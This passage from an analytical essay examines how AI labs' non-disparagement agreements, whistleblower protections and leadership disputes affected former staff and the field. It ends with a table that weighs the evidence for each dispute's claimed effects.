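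McCandlish also said that Anthropic had been removing these terms from its standard agreements since 1 June, about a week after OpenAI's reversal and a month before Habryka's post. The timing suggests that the scandal at OpenAI led Anthropic to review its own agreements. Habryka probably contributed by making Anthropic explain itself in public, which mattered to people who had signed and did not know whether they could talk about it. He criticised the company harshly, but he made a specific claim that it could check and answer.

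It is harder to say how much former employees have revealed that they would otherwise have withheld. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks. Kokotajlo signed the letter, but he had never signed OpenAI's agreement and could have spoken anyway. The following year, California passed SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at large AI companies. Its supporters could cite the OpenAI affair as an example, but the state might well have passed such protections without it.

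OpenAI and Anthropic could also change these agreements without delaying a model or giving up computing power, and both were competing for researchers who would not want to sign away their right to speak. Critics who ask a lab to stop training its next model are asking it to give up far more, so they cannot assume that a few damaging articles would be enough.

| Dispute | Effect claimed | Strength of the evidence | Main rival explanation |
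|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board crisis, 2023 | It removed cautious directors and drove out safety staff | Strong for the directors; weak for most of the staff | ChatGPT's success had already shifted priorities towards products |
| Present harms and extinction | Extinction warnings distract the public, and the quarrel keeps researchers apart | Experiments count against public distraction; the separation is real, but its cause is unclear | The two fields have different subjects, training and conferences |
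| OpenAI's subpoenas, 2025 | They cost critics money, time and insurance, and might frighten sources | Moderate; it comes mostly from the groups themselves | Insurers reacted to press coverage and the Musk lawsuit |
| Altman, Amodei and the Pentagon, 2026 | Hostility between leaders damaged cooperation between labs | Weak; no joint project is known to have stopped | Shared interests mattered more than the leaders' relationship |
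| Non-disparagement agreements, 2024 | Public pressure freed former staff to speak | Strong for the change of policy; weaker for what people then revealed | OpenAI said it was already revising its exit papers |
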